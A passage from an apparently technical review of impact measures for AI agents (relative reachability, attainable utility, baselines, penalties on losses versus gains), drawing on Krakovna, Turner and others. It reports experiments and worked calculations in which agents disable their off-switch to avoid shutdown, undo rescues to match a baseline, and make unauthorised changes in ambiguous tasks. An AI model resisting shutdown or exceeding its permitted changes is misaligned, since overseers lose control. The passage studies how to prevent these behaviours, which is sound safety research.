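A deeper objection to any measure that counts outcomes, including RR with equal weights, is that most outcomes differ in ways nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study how to measure the power that people retain when they work with machines. They construct cases in which the option with the highest empowerment gives a person endless influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have, while another option would let them attain any of those goals. They also compare empowerment with goal attainment and a third, related quantity in randomly generated worlds. The scores are correlated, but they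 rank the same state highest only about half the time.

### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the question of which states the agent can reach with the question of how well it could pursue various goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function. Turner and colleagues then define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

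∅ is the no-op action, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i. For each goal, we measure how much better or worse the agent could do at it after acting than after doing nothing, and we add up the differences. The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues then divide the sum by a scale factor, because otherwise expressing all the auxiliary rewards in units a tenth the size would make the penalty ten times larger.

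Turner worked through a small example by hand. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, enter the closet, or knock over the bucket, which paints a nearby square. Its task is to get the square painted. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it can't.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
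|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Painting rules out one goal, an unpainted square. Entering the closet rules out two, because the agent can't come back out or reach the bucket. Turner divides both penalties by a unit of 0.5, which stands for the impact of some small reference action. Painting earns 1 for the task and loses 0.25/0.5, so its final utility is 0.5. Entering the closet earns nothing and loses 0.5/0.5, so its final utility is −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and stops.

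The agent is penalized for getting stuck in the closet because this rules out other goals, even though nobody told it that getting stuck is bad. The agent spilled the paint deliberately, but an accidental spill would have carried the same penalty of 1/4.

AUP includes reachability as a special case. Suppose the agent has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state. The maximum expected discounted reward for that goal equals the state's discounted reachability. With these goals, and with only losses counted, AUP becomes RR.

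Armstrong and Levinstein had come close to this idea. One of their other candidate penalties measures how much knowing that the AI was switched on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set. But it uses expected utility, which depends on what will happen, rather than attainable utility, which depends on what could happen if the agent tried. If nobody plans to plant a garden, the expected number of roses is zero whether or not someone has salted the soil. Salting it lowers attainable utility, though, because it destroys the ability to grow roses.

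AUP measures the agent's ability to do things, rather than the ability of the people its actions affect. Daniel Filan raised this with Turner on AXRP, saying that when a robot breaks a vase, the harm seems to be that the owner can no longer do what they want with it, not that the robot can't. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to write down than a person's. He also argued that if the robot stays able to do the right thing, and people stay able to correct it, this limits how badly things can turn out for them. He admitted that the two kinds of ability can differ, since a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than its owner. AUP therefore uses the agent's ability as a stand-in for people's, which works better the more similar the two are.

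AUP can also fix RR's failure of proportionality if the designer picks suitable goals. With n vases and a separate auxiliary goal for keeping each one whole, breaking k vases rules out k goals, so the average penalty is k/n. With randomly generated goals, the penalty is not proportional to the number of breaks. Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay as long as it likes in the best state it can reach. The expected reward of the best of m such states is m/(m + 1). With two vases, the first break lowers this from 4/5 to 2/3, a loss of about 0.13, and the second lowers it to 1/2, a loss of about 0.17.

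Each broken vase adds more to the measured impact than the last, whereas under RR each adds less. With ten vases, breaking the first would add only about 0.001, because losing half of roughly a thousand reachable states barely reduces the agent's ability to achieve goals. This idealised calculation leaves out discounting and travel time, but it shows that defining impact as "change in the ability to achieve goals" doesn't determine how fast impact grows with damage unless the goals are specified.

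### A common form

Krakovna and colleagues call RR and AUP *value-difference measures*, after the structure they noticed in both:

d(s, s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Distance and unreachability can also be rearranged to fit this formula. Unreachability is the case where x is only the baseline state, because the reachability of any state from itself is 1.

| Measure | What x ranges over | What Vₓ is | What f counts |
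|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Chosen variables | The variable's current value | Losses and gains |
| Unreachability | The baseline state only | Reachability of that state | Losses (no gain is possible) |
| Relative reachability | All states | Reachability of x | Losses |
| Attainable utility | Auxiliary goals | Most reward attainable for x | Losses and gains |

In this formula, unreachability puts all its weight on one state, which is why it failed on Box. Empowerment doesn't fit the formula because it adds up the agent's options before comparing the totals. A new option can therefore cancel a lost one, which explains its trouble with swaps. A value-difference measure compares each option before adding up the differences, but this only helps if f prevents gains from cancelling losses, as both the truncated and the absolute versions do.

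Later papers fill in the formula in other ways. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has the agent estimate the value of imagined situations and penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses.

That flexibility is useful to engineers, but it weakens any claim that the formula itself captures impact, because a formula that allows box coordinates, reachability and arbitrary scores as V excludes very little. If there is a natural concept here, it must lie in the choice of V. In RR and AUP, V describes what the agent could still bring about, whereas in distance measures it describes the current state.

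### Comparing the measures on Box

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues revised their paper and compared unreachability, RR and AUP. They combined each deviation measure with several baselines and tuned the penalty weight for each combination. Their agents used *tabular Q-learning*, a simple method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for every combination of state and action, and corrects an estimate a little after every step. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated every run with 20 random seeds. They then judged the agents by the hidden performance score, rescaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

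On Box, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. RR and AUP scored close to 1. (In two other gridworlds, Sushi and Vase, the choice of baseline matters much more.)

The failure of unreachability is stronger evidence than the success of RR and AUP. The experimenters looked for a weight that would make unreachability work and didn't find one, as we would expect from a penalty that is the same for both pushes. RR and AUP succeeded with weights tuned against a hidden score, which a designer in the real world wouldn't have. This is less worrying for Box, because a wide range of weights worked for RR there in 2018, but the same may not be true of other environments.

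Turner and colleagues got a similar result with their own version of the grid and randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary Q-learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, but RR and every variant of AUP they tried did not.

Both measures pass, so we can't use these experiments to tell which is better. We also can't use them to check whether a measure is proportional to the damage, because there is only one box to ruin. A better test of that would make the agent choose between ruining three boxes and ruining four.

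Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested AUP in much larger worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent moves through a grid of living cells, sees a 25-by-25 window of the grid, and can create or destroy cells next to it. Turner told AXRP that AUP performed well there with a single auxiliary goal.

To score side effects, the experimenters compared the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have formed without the agent. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of moving that turns one pattern into the other. An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4. This score is a distance between state variables, the kind of measure that failed as a penalty on Box. It is still sensible for grading the agent here because the experimenters had already decided that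 the green cells were what mattered.

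## What the agent's effect is compared with

Unlike the Box gridworld, most environments change even when the agent does nothing. People eat their lunch and cars keep moving, and a designer has to decide which of these changes to penalize the agent for. The baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not that is good, so that the measure penalizes the agent only for what it did.

### The world as the agent found it

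The starting-state baseline compares every later state with the one in which the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in 2019 in Sushi, a gridworld version of their conveyor-belt restaurant. The belt carries the dish one square closer to the customer after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for taking longer. Reaching the goal takes the same number of steps whether the agent leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt by stepping into its square.

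With this baseline, the RR and AUP penalties made the agent's behaviour worse. Agents with these penalties took the dish off the belt, because if the customer ate it, every state that contains sushi would be out of reach. They scored 0, where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and usually left it alone.

Unreachability did not lead to interference here, but only because its penalty has no influence on the agent's choices. As on Box, the penalty is at the maximum whatever the agent does.

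### A world in which the agent did nothing

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the person eats the sushi too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. With this baseline, every measure came close to the desired behaviour in the Sushi environment.

A second gridworld, Vase, shows the drawback, which is called offsetting. The agent earns 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks, and the episode then continues until step 20. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent with discounted RR rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

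The penalty for a whole vase comes from discounting. An agent with a whole vase can still reach the states in which the vase is broken, but they are a little further away than they would be if it had already broken. Without discounting, an RR agent that counted only losses paid nothing for the rescue, because it could have broken the vase at any time, and it left the vase where it was. (The choice of summary function matters here as well.)

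Lowering the weight λ doesn't solve this. When the agent decides whether to put the vase back, it already has its reward of 50 and can earn nothing more, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make it do so. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best weight, but the discounted RR agent still failed.

Naiff and Goel describe a slower version of the same problem. An agent may have made a large change long ago, perhaps because the task was worth it or because it wasn't yet using an impact measure. Under the inaction baseline, it has a continuing reason to reverse that change, however much harm the reversal does. Suppose a robot drained a marsh ten years ago and people have since built houses there. Flooding the land again would bring the world closer to what it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

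### One step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing and keeps everything that happened before it. In Vase, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, on the same step that it earns the reward. On the next step, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back no longer brings the agent closer to the baseline.

| Baseline | Sushi, with RR or AUP | Vase, with discounted RR |
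|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

Researchers were still using this baseline in 2025. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts it because the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for the effects of a single action and is never penalized for doing nothing.

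But the stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, just as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken whatever the agent did in its latest step, so the agent is never penalized.

Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. Starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, we simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from then on, and compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues do this by replacing each value Vₓ in their formula with a *rollout value*:

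RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the simulation that starts from s. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so RVₓ is a weighted average of the values of the simulated states, with earlier states counting more.

Suppose the goal of keeping the vase whole has value 1 while the agent can still achieve it and 0 once the vase has broken. If the agent leaves the vase on its shelf, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.19 when γ = 0.9. The measure penalizes the agent for the difference of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

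The difference in this example is γ raised to the length of the delay. If the belt took fifty steps instead of two, the difference would be about 0.005 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.61 with γ = 0.99. A low γ therefore means almost no penalty for slow damage. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two simulations at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses whatever happens after that step.

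Rollouts can also catch machines that the agent leaves running, because a second agent keeps acting after the agent that built it stops. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* suggests auxiliary rewards that nothing would earn if the agent stayed idle, so that building an active helper adds to the penalty. It also points out that rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline back into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper.

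### Damage that is already on its way

With rollouts, the impact measure penalizes the agent when it sets some harm in motion. After that, the harm is part of what happens by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

Suppose an agent is building a nuclear power plant, and the reactor is about to start up before the agent has added the safety features. If the agent stops now, the plant will run and release radiation, so the stepwise baseline includes the radiation, and adding the safety features counts as a deviation from it. If the agent had built the safety features first, it would never have been penalized for radiation. Because it built the reactor first, it was penalized when radiation became the default, and adding the safety features doesn't cancel that penalty. Some versions even penalize it a second time for preventing the leak.

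It's reasonable to penalize the agent for doing the work in the riskier order, since someone might have switched the agent off halfway through. But once it has incurred that penalty, the measure penalizes a safe plant at least as much as a leaking one.

Krakovna described a similar case in 2020. An agent has to drive along a straight road to a destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A rollout from the moment of acceleration ends with the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the death as soon as it speeds up, even if it intends to brake. When it reaches the light, driving on is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking probably would. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the pedestrian is unharmed if the car never sets off.

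The same failure occurs with the open front door from the shopping example. Lindner and colleagues add a vase inside the house that the wind will knock over if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it.

Lindner and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that the agent does nothing for the rest of the rollout. Under this assumption, the measure penalizes accelerating as if the agent would never brake. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, so that an agent that plans to brake at the light would receive only a small penalty for accelerating. This seems better for ordinary driving, but it gives up the penalty Turner wanted on plans that are dangerous to interrupt. If someone might really switch the agent off partway through a plan, the rollout in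 which it does nothing is the relevant one.

### Which effects the agent should undo

Krakovna concluded that there is a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes every reason for the agent to undo what it has done, so the agent doesn't put the vase back on the belt. But the agent also has no reason to prevent a harm that its earlier action will cause later. The inaction baseline keeps both the reason to prevent the harm and the reason to put the vase back.

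Krakovna's preferred solution was to return to the inaction baseline and use the task reward to handle the bad cases. In Vase, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for picking it up. If a whole vase brings a penalty of 0.3 and a reward of 1 per step, putting it back avoids the penalty but loses the larger reward, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent gets no reward for an open door, so it still has a reason to close it. This solution relies on the designer to specify what the task is meant to achieve, which she thought was fair because the reward is already meant to specify what the agent *should* do.

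Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, the states that follow a completed task can have side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore them. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion, because the agent earns its reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being shut down. The third objection seems the most serious to me, because preventing a side effect as minor as a broken vase shouldn't make the agent resist shutdown.

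For tasks that reward the agent only at real milestones, Krakovna proposed an alternative in which the designer restarts the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the rescued vase is part of the baseline. Until the agent reaches the shop, closing the door still lowers its penalty. This method fails if the designer also gives small rewards for progress, because a reward for getting through the doorway would make the open door part of the baseline.

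Lindner and colleagues propose sorting the effects with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Under their rule, the agent may not interfere with the effects of reaching the goal, but may undo anything else. The vase stays whole because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must leave it whole. The open door is a cause of getting to the shop, not an effect of it, so the agent may close it. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

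Even when the goal is clear, the rule can preserve effects that people don't want. If the goal is a running power plant, its effects include electric light in people's homes and pollution in the river. The rule would forbid the agent to undo either, but in Krakovna's example on AXRP, we would want it to clean up the pollution. A causal graph can separate the means of doing a task from its consequences, but it doesn't show which consequences people wanted.

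Naiff and Goel consider using a time limit instead. The agent picks a plan for the next several steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This gives it a reason to close the door within that period, but not to flood a marsh it drained ten years ago. They think some short-term offsetting is useful, but that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have made decisions that depend on them. The agent still ignores damage that appears after the period ends, and someone has to choose the period's length.

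### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines depend on the no-op action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. If the agent is driving on a winding road, turning it off means a crash. They point out that such an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't always help, because the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, as Lindner and colleagues note.

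A better default would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that this is hard to define without referring to the task. Experts could write a safe default policy for each kind of machine, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

An impact measure that compares an agent's effect with what would happen if its software stopped can treat the same action differently in two nearly identical cars. Suppose only one car has a device that steers to the roadside and stops if the driving software fails. The same software drives both cars along the same road and spills the same coffee. The measure penalizes the spill only in the car with the device, even though the device never came on, because the other car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway if the software had stopped. What would happen in each car if the software stopped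 is a fact that engineers could test. Using that as the comparison is the designer's convention, because nothing about the cars makes it the right one.

The choice of baseline can change which action has the lower impact, and so what the agent does. In Sushi, leaving the dish on the belt has more impact than taking it off under the starting-state baseline, and less under the inaction baseline. By contrast, measuring mountains from the sea floor instead of sea level would change every height but not which mountain is taller.

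Armstrong and Levinstein tried to base the comparison on a real event. In their design, the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They compare the world given that the signal got through with the world given that it didn't. This avoids having to define what it would mean for a running AI to do nothing. The gas is a sensible choice because a blocked signal is weak evidence about anything else. If the most likely reason for the AI to stay off were a power cut, the baseline would be a world with a power cut.

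Comparing with a world without the AI also accounts for the effects of its presence, which remain even when it does nothing. A security robot that stands still all night may deter burglars, so a warehouse with an idle robot differs from a warehouse without one. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people can't tell whether it is on and only its decisions can make a visible difference.

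But if the signal were blocked, the operators would notice the failure and probably try again, so the AI would soon be running anyway. That isn't quite the world Armstrong and Levinstein want as a baseline, so they suggest adapting other methods to make the AI disregard those later attempts. With that change, the designer has again stipulated part of the baseline.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* takes a similar approach with Markov decision processes. It represents the world without the agent by a separate set of transition probabilities, rather than by one of the agent's actions, such as a no-op. This is cleaner, but it makes the baseline harder to learn, because an agent can observe what happens when it does nothing but can never observe a world in which it wasn't deployed.

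Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities addresses a different weakness, which is relying on one exact alternative history. In their breakfast example, it keeps one voter's whim from counting as a large impact. Lindner and colleagues recommend this approach for environments where small disturbances grow, but in 2021 they knew of no impact measure that had implemented it.

In this proposal, however, the probabilities are the AI's own estimates, so an AI that could predict how the voter would react would assign a large impact to the same breakfast. Using probabilities also doesn't remove the need for a default. Lindner and colleagues' version compares the outcomes of the agent's actions with those of the actions that the baseline prescribes.

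Some recent proposals openly stipulate the default. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines an AUP-style penalty with separate rewards for deference, honesty and keeping the off-switch usable. The penalty compares each action with a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is. The agent can act, wait for a human or shut down, but it can't take the symbolic inaction, which exists only in the calculation. In a world that changes by itself, this comparison would bring back the problem from Sushi, because the person's meal would count as a change.

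*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives each action its own default, a safer action that serves the same intent. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed deletion. Before an agent acts, the system calculates an insurance charge for the extra risk of the action compared with its default. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, because an operator who could choose them afterwards would pick whichever made the charge smallest. Chen proves that the charge is well defined once the contract also fixes four other things, including how the agent continues after either action, but explicitly doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable charge.

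This avoids the absurdity of the crashing car, because a designer can pair each manoeuvre with a cautious alternative. But Turner's criteria would require a single default for every agent in every environment, and this approach doesn't provide one.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* compares the changes an agent makes with the changes the user authorised, rather than with a world where the agent does nothing. Permission to move one meeting doesn't cover cancelling the whole series, and permission to answer a customer doesn't cover commenting on a linked internal ticket. If a request is ambiguous, the agent may not change anything until it has asked what the user meant. The models were instructed to ask in such cases but still went ahead and changed something in 38.8% of them.

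With this comparison, the requested changes carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to undo them, and a careless extra email counts as impact even if something worse would have happened by default. The researchers call their boundary an explicit default and don't claim it is universally correct. They also had to specify the permitted changes for every task, which brings the method much closer to the lists that impact measures were supposed to replace.

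## Whether to penalise losses, gains or both

When an agent catches a falling vase, it changes the outcome as much as when it knocks over a vase that was safe. In both cases, the vase ends up whole or broken depending on whether the agent acts. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used this symmetry to argue against measuring impact as a distance between states.

When an agent breaks a safe vase that is whole in the baseline, the penalty is d(broken, whole). When an agent saves a falling vase that is broken in the baseline, the penalty is d(whole, broken). The two penalties are equal because a distance is *symmetric*, meaning that it is the same in both directions.

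Unreachability is asymmetric, because the agent can break a vase but can't restore it. In relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP), whether the penalty covers losses, gains or both depends on the summary function f, which turns each change in value into a contribution to the penalty.

### One family of summary functions

Write Δ for the baseline value minus the actual value, so that Δ is positive when the agent has lost some ability and negative when it has gained some. Researchers have proposed three summary functions:

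- truncated: f(Δ) = max(Δ, 0), which counts only losses
- absolute: f(Δ) = |Δ|, which counts losses and gains alike
- gains only: f(Δ) = max(−Δ, 0)

The absolute function is the sum of the other two, because Δ can't be a loss and a gain at once. All three therefore belong to one family:

f(Δ) = a · max(Δ, 0) + b · max(−Δ, 0)

RR normally has a = 1 and b = 0, and AUP has a = 1 and b = 1. Doubling both a and b has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight λ, so the real choice is the ratio of b to a. For example, a designer could penalise gains a quarter as much as losses.

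Whether a measure penalises losses, gains or both can change which of two actions has the higher impact. In the earlier world with two vases, vase 1 is safe and vase 2 is about to fall, so if the agent does nothing, vase 1 stays whole and vase 2 breaks. The table gives the change in undiscounted reachability, averaged over the four possible states.

| What the agent does | States lost | States gained | Losses only | Absolute | Gains only |
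|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches vase 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Catches vase 2 but breaks vase 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Breaks vase 1 and lets vase 2 fall | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the third row, one state's reachability falls from 1 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The truncated function counts only the fall, while the absolute function counts both changes.

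The absolute penalty is higher for saving both vases than for ending up with two broken ones whenever b is more than half of a. This ranking also depends on the list of things that might be valuable. With just two goals, keeping vase 1 whole and keeping vase 2 whole, catching vase 2 and breaking vase 1 would each change one value by 1, so the absolute penalties would be equal.

A negative b would reward the agent for creating options. If b = −a, then f(Δ) is a multiple of Δ, and gains cancel losses, which was also the problem with empowerment. The baseline also stops mattering if it is the starting state or the inaction baseline, because the agent can't change the values in either one, so it minimises the penalty by having as many options as possible. This brings back the problem from Sushi. In Krakovna's example on AXRP, the agent has a reason to take away a person's sandwich before they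 can eat it. The baseline prevents this interference only if the agent gets no credit for gains.

### The case for ignoring gains

The argument for counting only losses is that an agent should not be penalised as much for preventing harm as for causing it. With discounting, preventing harm still incurs a small penalty. In a world with a single vase and γ = 0.9, the truncated RR penalty is 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.05 for saving it, because saving it leaves the broken state one step away. The absolute penalty, which counts both gains and losses, is 0.55 in both cases.

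Krakovna originally thought a measure needed this asymmetry to avoid offsetting. She later concluded that it didn't, because the stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting whichever summary function the designer picks. But she still thought it was bad for a measure to treat causing an event the same as preventing it, particularly when the event is irreversible.

Her example was a car that will crash unless the agent keeps steering. Under an absolute penalty, steering counts as a large impact because it prevents the crash, and the penalty grows with the harm prevented. Suppose the reward for arriving is 1, λ is 0.1, and a crash would change the measured values by 5 in total. The penalty for steering is 0.5, so the agent keeps steering. If there were a crowd at the roadside and the crash would change the values by 20, the penalty would be 2, which is more than the reward for arriving, so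 the agent would let the car crash.

Turner's answer was to treat the whole trip as one action, switching on the self-driving car, and compare it with leaving the car parked. Krakovna saw several problems with this. The agent would find it harder to learn which part of the trip had caused the penalty. The baseline would branch off at the start of the trip, so the agent would again be penalised for how other people reacted to the car. And a designer can't always foresee when doing nothing will become dangerous. Turner thought designers could usually avoid such situations, for example by keeping the agent in a laboratory. That may be true for a system that answers questions, but not for a self-driving car, which has to operate on the road.

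### The case for penalising gains as well

Turner and colleagues penalise gains so that people can still correct the agent. They acknowledge that this seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the goal its designers really meant. But the agent has to remain able to pursue the right goal, and people have to remain able to give it that goal. Suppose a factory robot predicts that someone will switch it off unless it hides. A robot that is off can't achieve anything, so hiding makes nearly every goal more attainable than the baseline does, and a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

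Turner calculated the penalty for an agent on a row of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for standing on each square. The agent believes that a person will switch it off with probability 0.95. If it does nothing, it expects to achieve any given goal with probability 0.05. If it disables the switch, it is certain to achieve that goal. The average change is 0.95, and dividing by the impact unit of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.9. The agent can earn at most 1 from its task, so disabling the switch isn't worthwhile. If it switches itself off instead, its chance of achieving each goal falls from 0.05 to 0, for a penalty of 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from resisting shutdown and, more weakly, from shutting itself down.

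If only losses counted, the agent's penalty for stopping anyone else from switching it off would fall from 1.9 to zero, and its penalty for switching itself off would stay at 0.1.

The same calculation shows that the penalty depends on how likely the agent thinks shutdown is. If the probability of shutdown is p, disabling the switch has a penalty of 2p. An agent that needs to stay on to complete a task worth 1 gains p by disabling the switch, so the penalty exceeds the gain at every probability. But if the switch is also in the agent's way, removing it saves some time as well. When p is 0.001, the penalty is only 0.002, and a small saving outweighs it. The absolute penalty stops this agent from disabling the switch to avoid shutdown, but not from disabling it for other reasons when the agent expects nobody to use it.

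In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner conjectured that penalising gains would lead an AUP agent to avoid general self-improvement, because becoming more capable makes many goals more attainable. He expected the agent to make only the minimal improvements its task required.

### Experiments with a vase and an off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested RR and AUP in truncated versions, which penalise only losses, and absolute versions, which also penalise gains. The choice made little difference in the Sushi environment, and in Vase it mattered only with the inaction baseline. With that baseline and undiscounted RR, the agent left the rescued vase alone when the penalty counted only losses. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent was penalised on every step that the vase stayed intact, so it put the vase back on the belt.

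Every absolute penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline led to offsetting, and so did the truncated version of discounted RR. The truncated version of AUP sometimes avoided offsetting, which surprised them. They suspected that the agent's learning hadn't converged.

Turner and colleagues designed an environment, known as both Correction and Survival Incentive, to test whether an agent accepts shutdown. The agent can disable an off-switch by walking into it. If it doesn't do so within two steps, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal. The experimenters want the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it then fails its task.

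Turner and colleagues compared standard AUP with a version that was identical except that it counted only decreases. Both used the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts up to step nine. The decrease-only agent disabled the switch, while standard AUP left it alone. Both passed the other four tests, which concerned the box in the corner, a person in the agent's path, offsetting and interference.

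Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. The agent disabled the switch under the truncated versions of RR and AUP, but not under the absolute versions.

| Test | Measure | Losses only | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, inaction baseline | RR, undiscounted | Leaves the vase safe | Puts it back to break |
| Vase, inaction baseline | RR, discounted | Puts it back to break | Puts it back to break |
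| Vase, stepwise baseline | RR or AUP | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the vase safe |
| Off-switch, inaction baseline | RR or AUP | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |
| Off-switch, stepwise baseline with rollouts | AUP | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |

With the inaction baseline, no version of RR or AUP reliably passed both Vase and the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues found that absolute AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five of their tests, and they expected RR to do the same with the same design choices. This suggests that RR and AUP differed in these environments mainly because of the summary function and the baseline, rather than the choice between states and goals.

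Penalising gains isn't enough to protect the off-switch. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The measured gain is 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with a future in which the shutdown happens. The AUP agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and with λ that high it never ended an episode by reaching its main goal.

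The off-switch results also depend on details of the environment. With the starting-state baseline, none of Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled the switch, which they thought was probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' AUP agent did disable it with that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues add that the difference between truncated and absolute penalties didn't appear in an older gridworld, Safe Interruptibility, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. A person watching a robot would probably say it had been stopped in either case, so the result is weak evidence about shutdown in general if it changes with how a programmer represents stopping.

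An agent penalised with unreachability, which can only count losses, also left the switch alone under the inaction baseline. This is probably because unreachability depends only on whether the agent can reach the baseline state, which here is being off. An agent that has disabled its switch can no longer reach that state. RR averages over every state, so losing that one adds little to the penalty. An asymmetric measure can therefore protect an off-switch, although this one fails on Box.

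### Why the two aims conflict

Before either group ran these comparisons, Krakovna had predicted most of the pattern by listing the design choices separately. The absolute function would remove the incentive to survive, as Turner's corrigibility criterion requires, but would penalise preventing an event as much as causing it. The truncated function would avoid that equal penalty but leave the incentive to survive.

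The conflict arises because f depends only on the size and direction of a change in value. Suppose that catching a vase raises some value by g, and that disabling an off-switch raises an equally weighted value by g. Each action then contributes f(−g) to the penalty, so the measure penalises both or neither. No choice of a and b lets a designer encourage the first action and discourage the second.

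The vase and the switch also both involve an event that will happen by default and that the agent can prevent. Krakovna pointed out that the switch in the gridworld could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Similarly, a robot should let its owner turn it off but get out of the way of a falling shelf, even though either would stop it from working. To behave correctly in both cases, the agent needs to know where the threat comes from, and the gridworld doesn't include that information.

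Penalising gains also affects how the agent treats people's reactions. Turner worried that, with an absolute version of RR, the agent would want to stop anyone from doing anything new in response to its actions, since new activity makes new states reachable. Krakovna replied that under the stepwise baseline, those reactions become part of the default once the agent has acted, so the agent has no reason to suppress them afterwards. When choosing an action, it would still prefer those that led people to change less. She thought this preference was good because it discourages the agent from setting off large chains of events. Turner agreed that the preference would be good if a reasonable person applied it, but feared an agent might restrict people's reactions beforehand as tightly as it could.

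If an agent publishes a useful discovery, for example, other people will build on it. Under an absolute penalty, the agent has a reason to keep the discovery obscure. A truncated penalty would give it no such reason unless the new work also closed off some options.

### Whether a penalty on gains cripples useful agents

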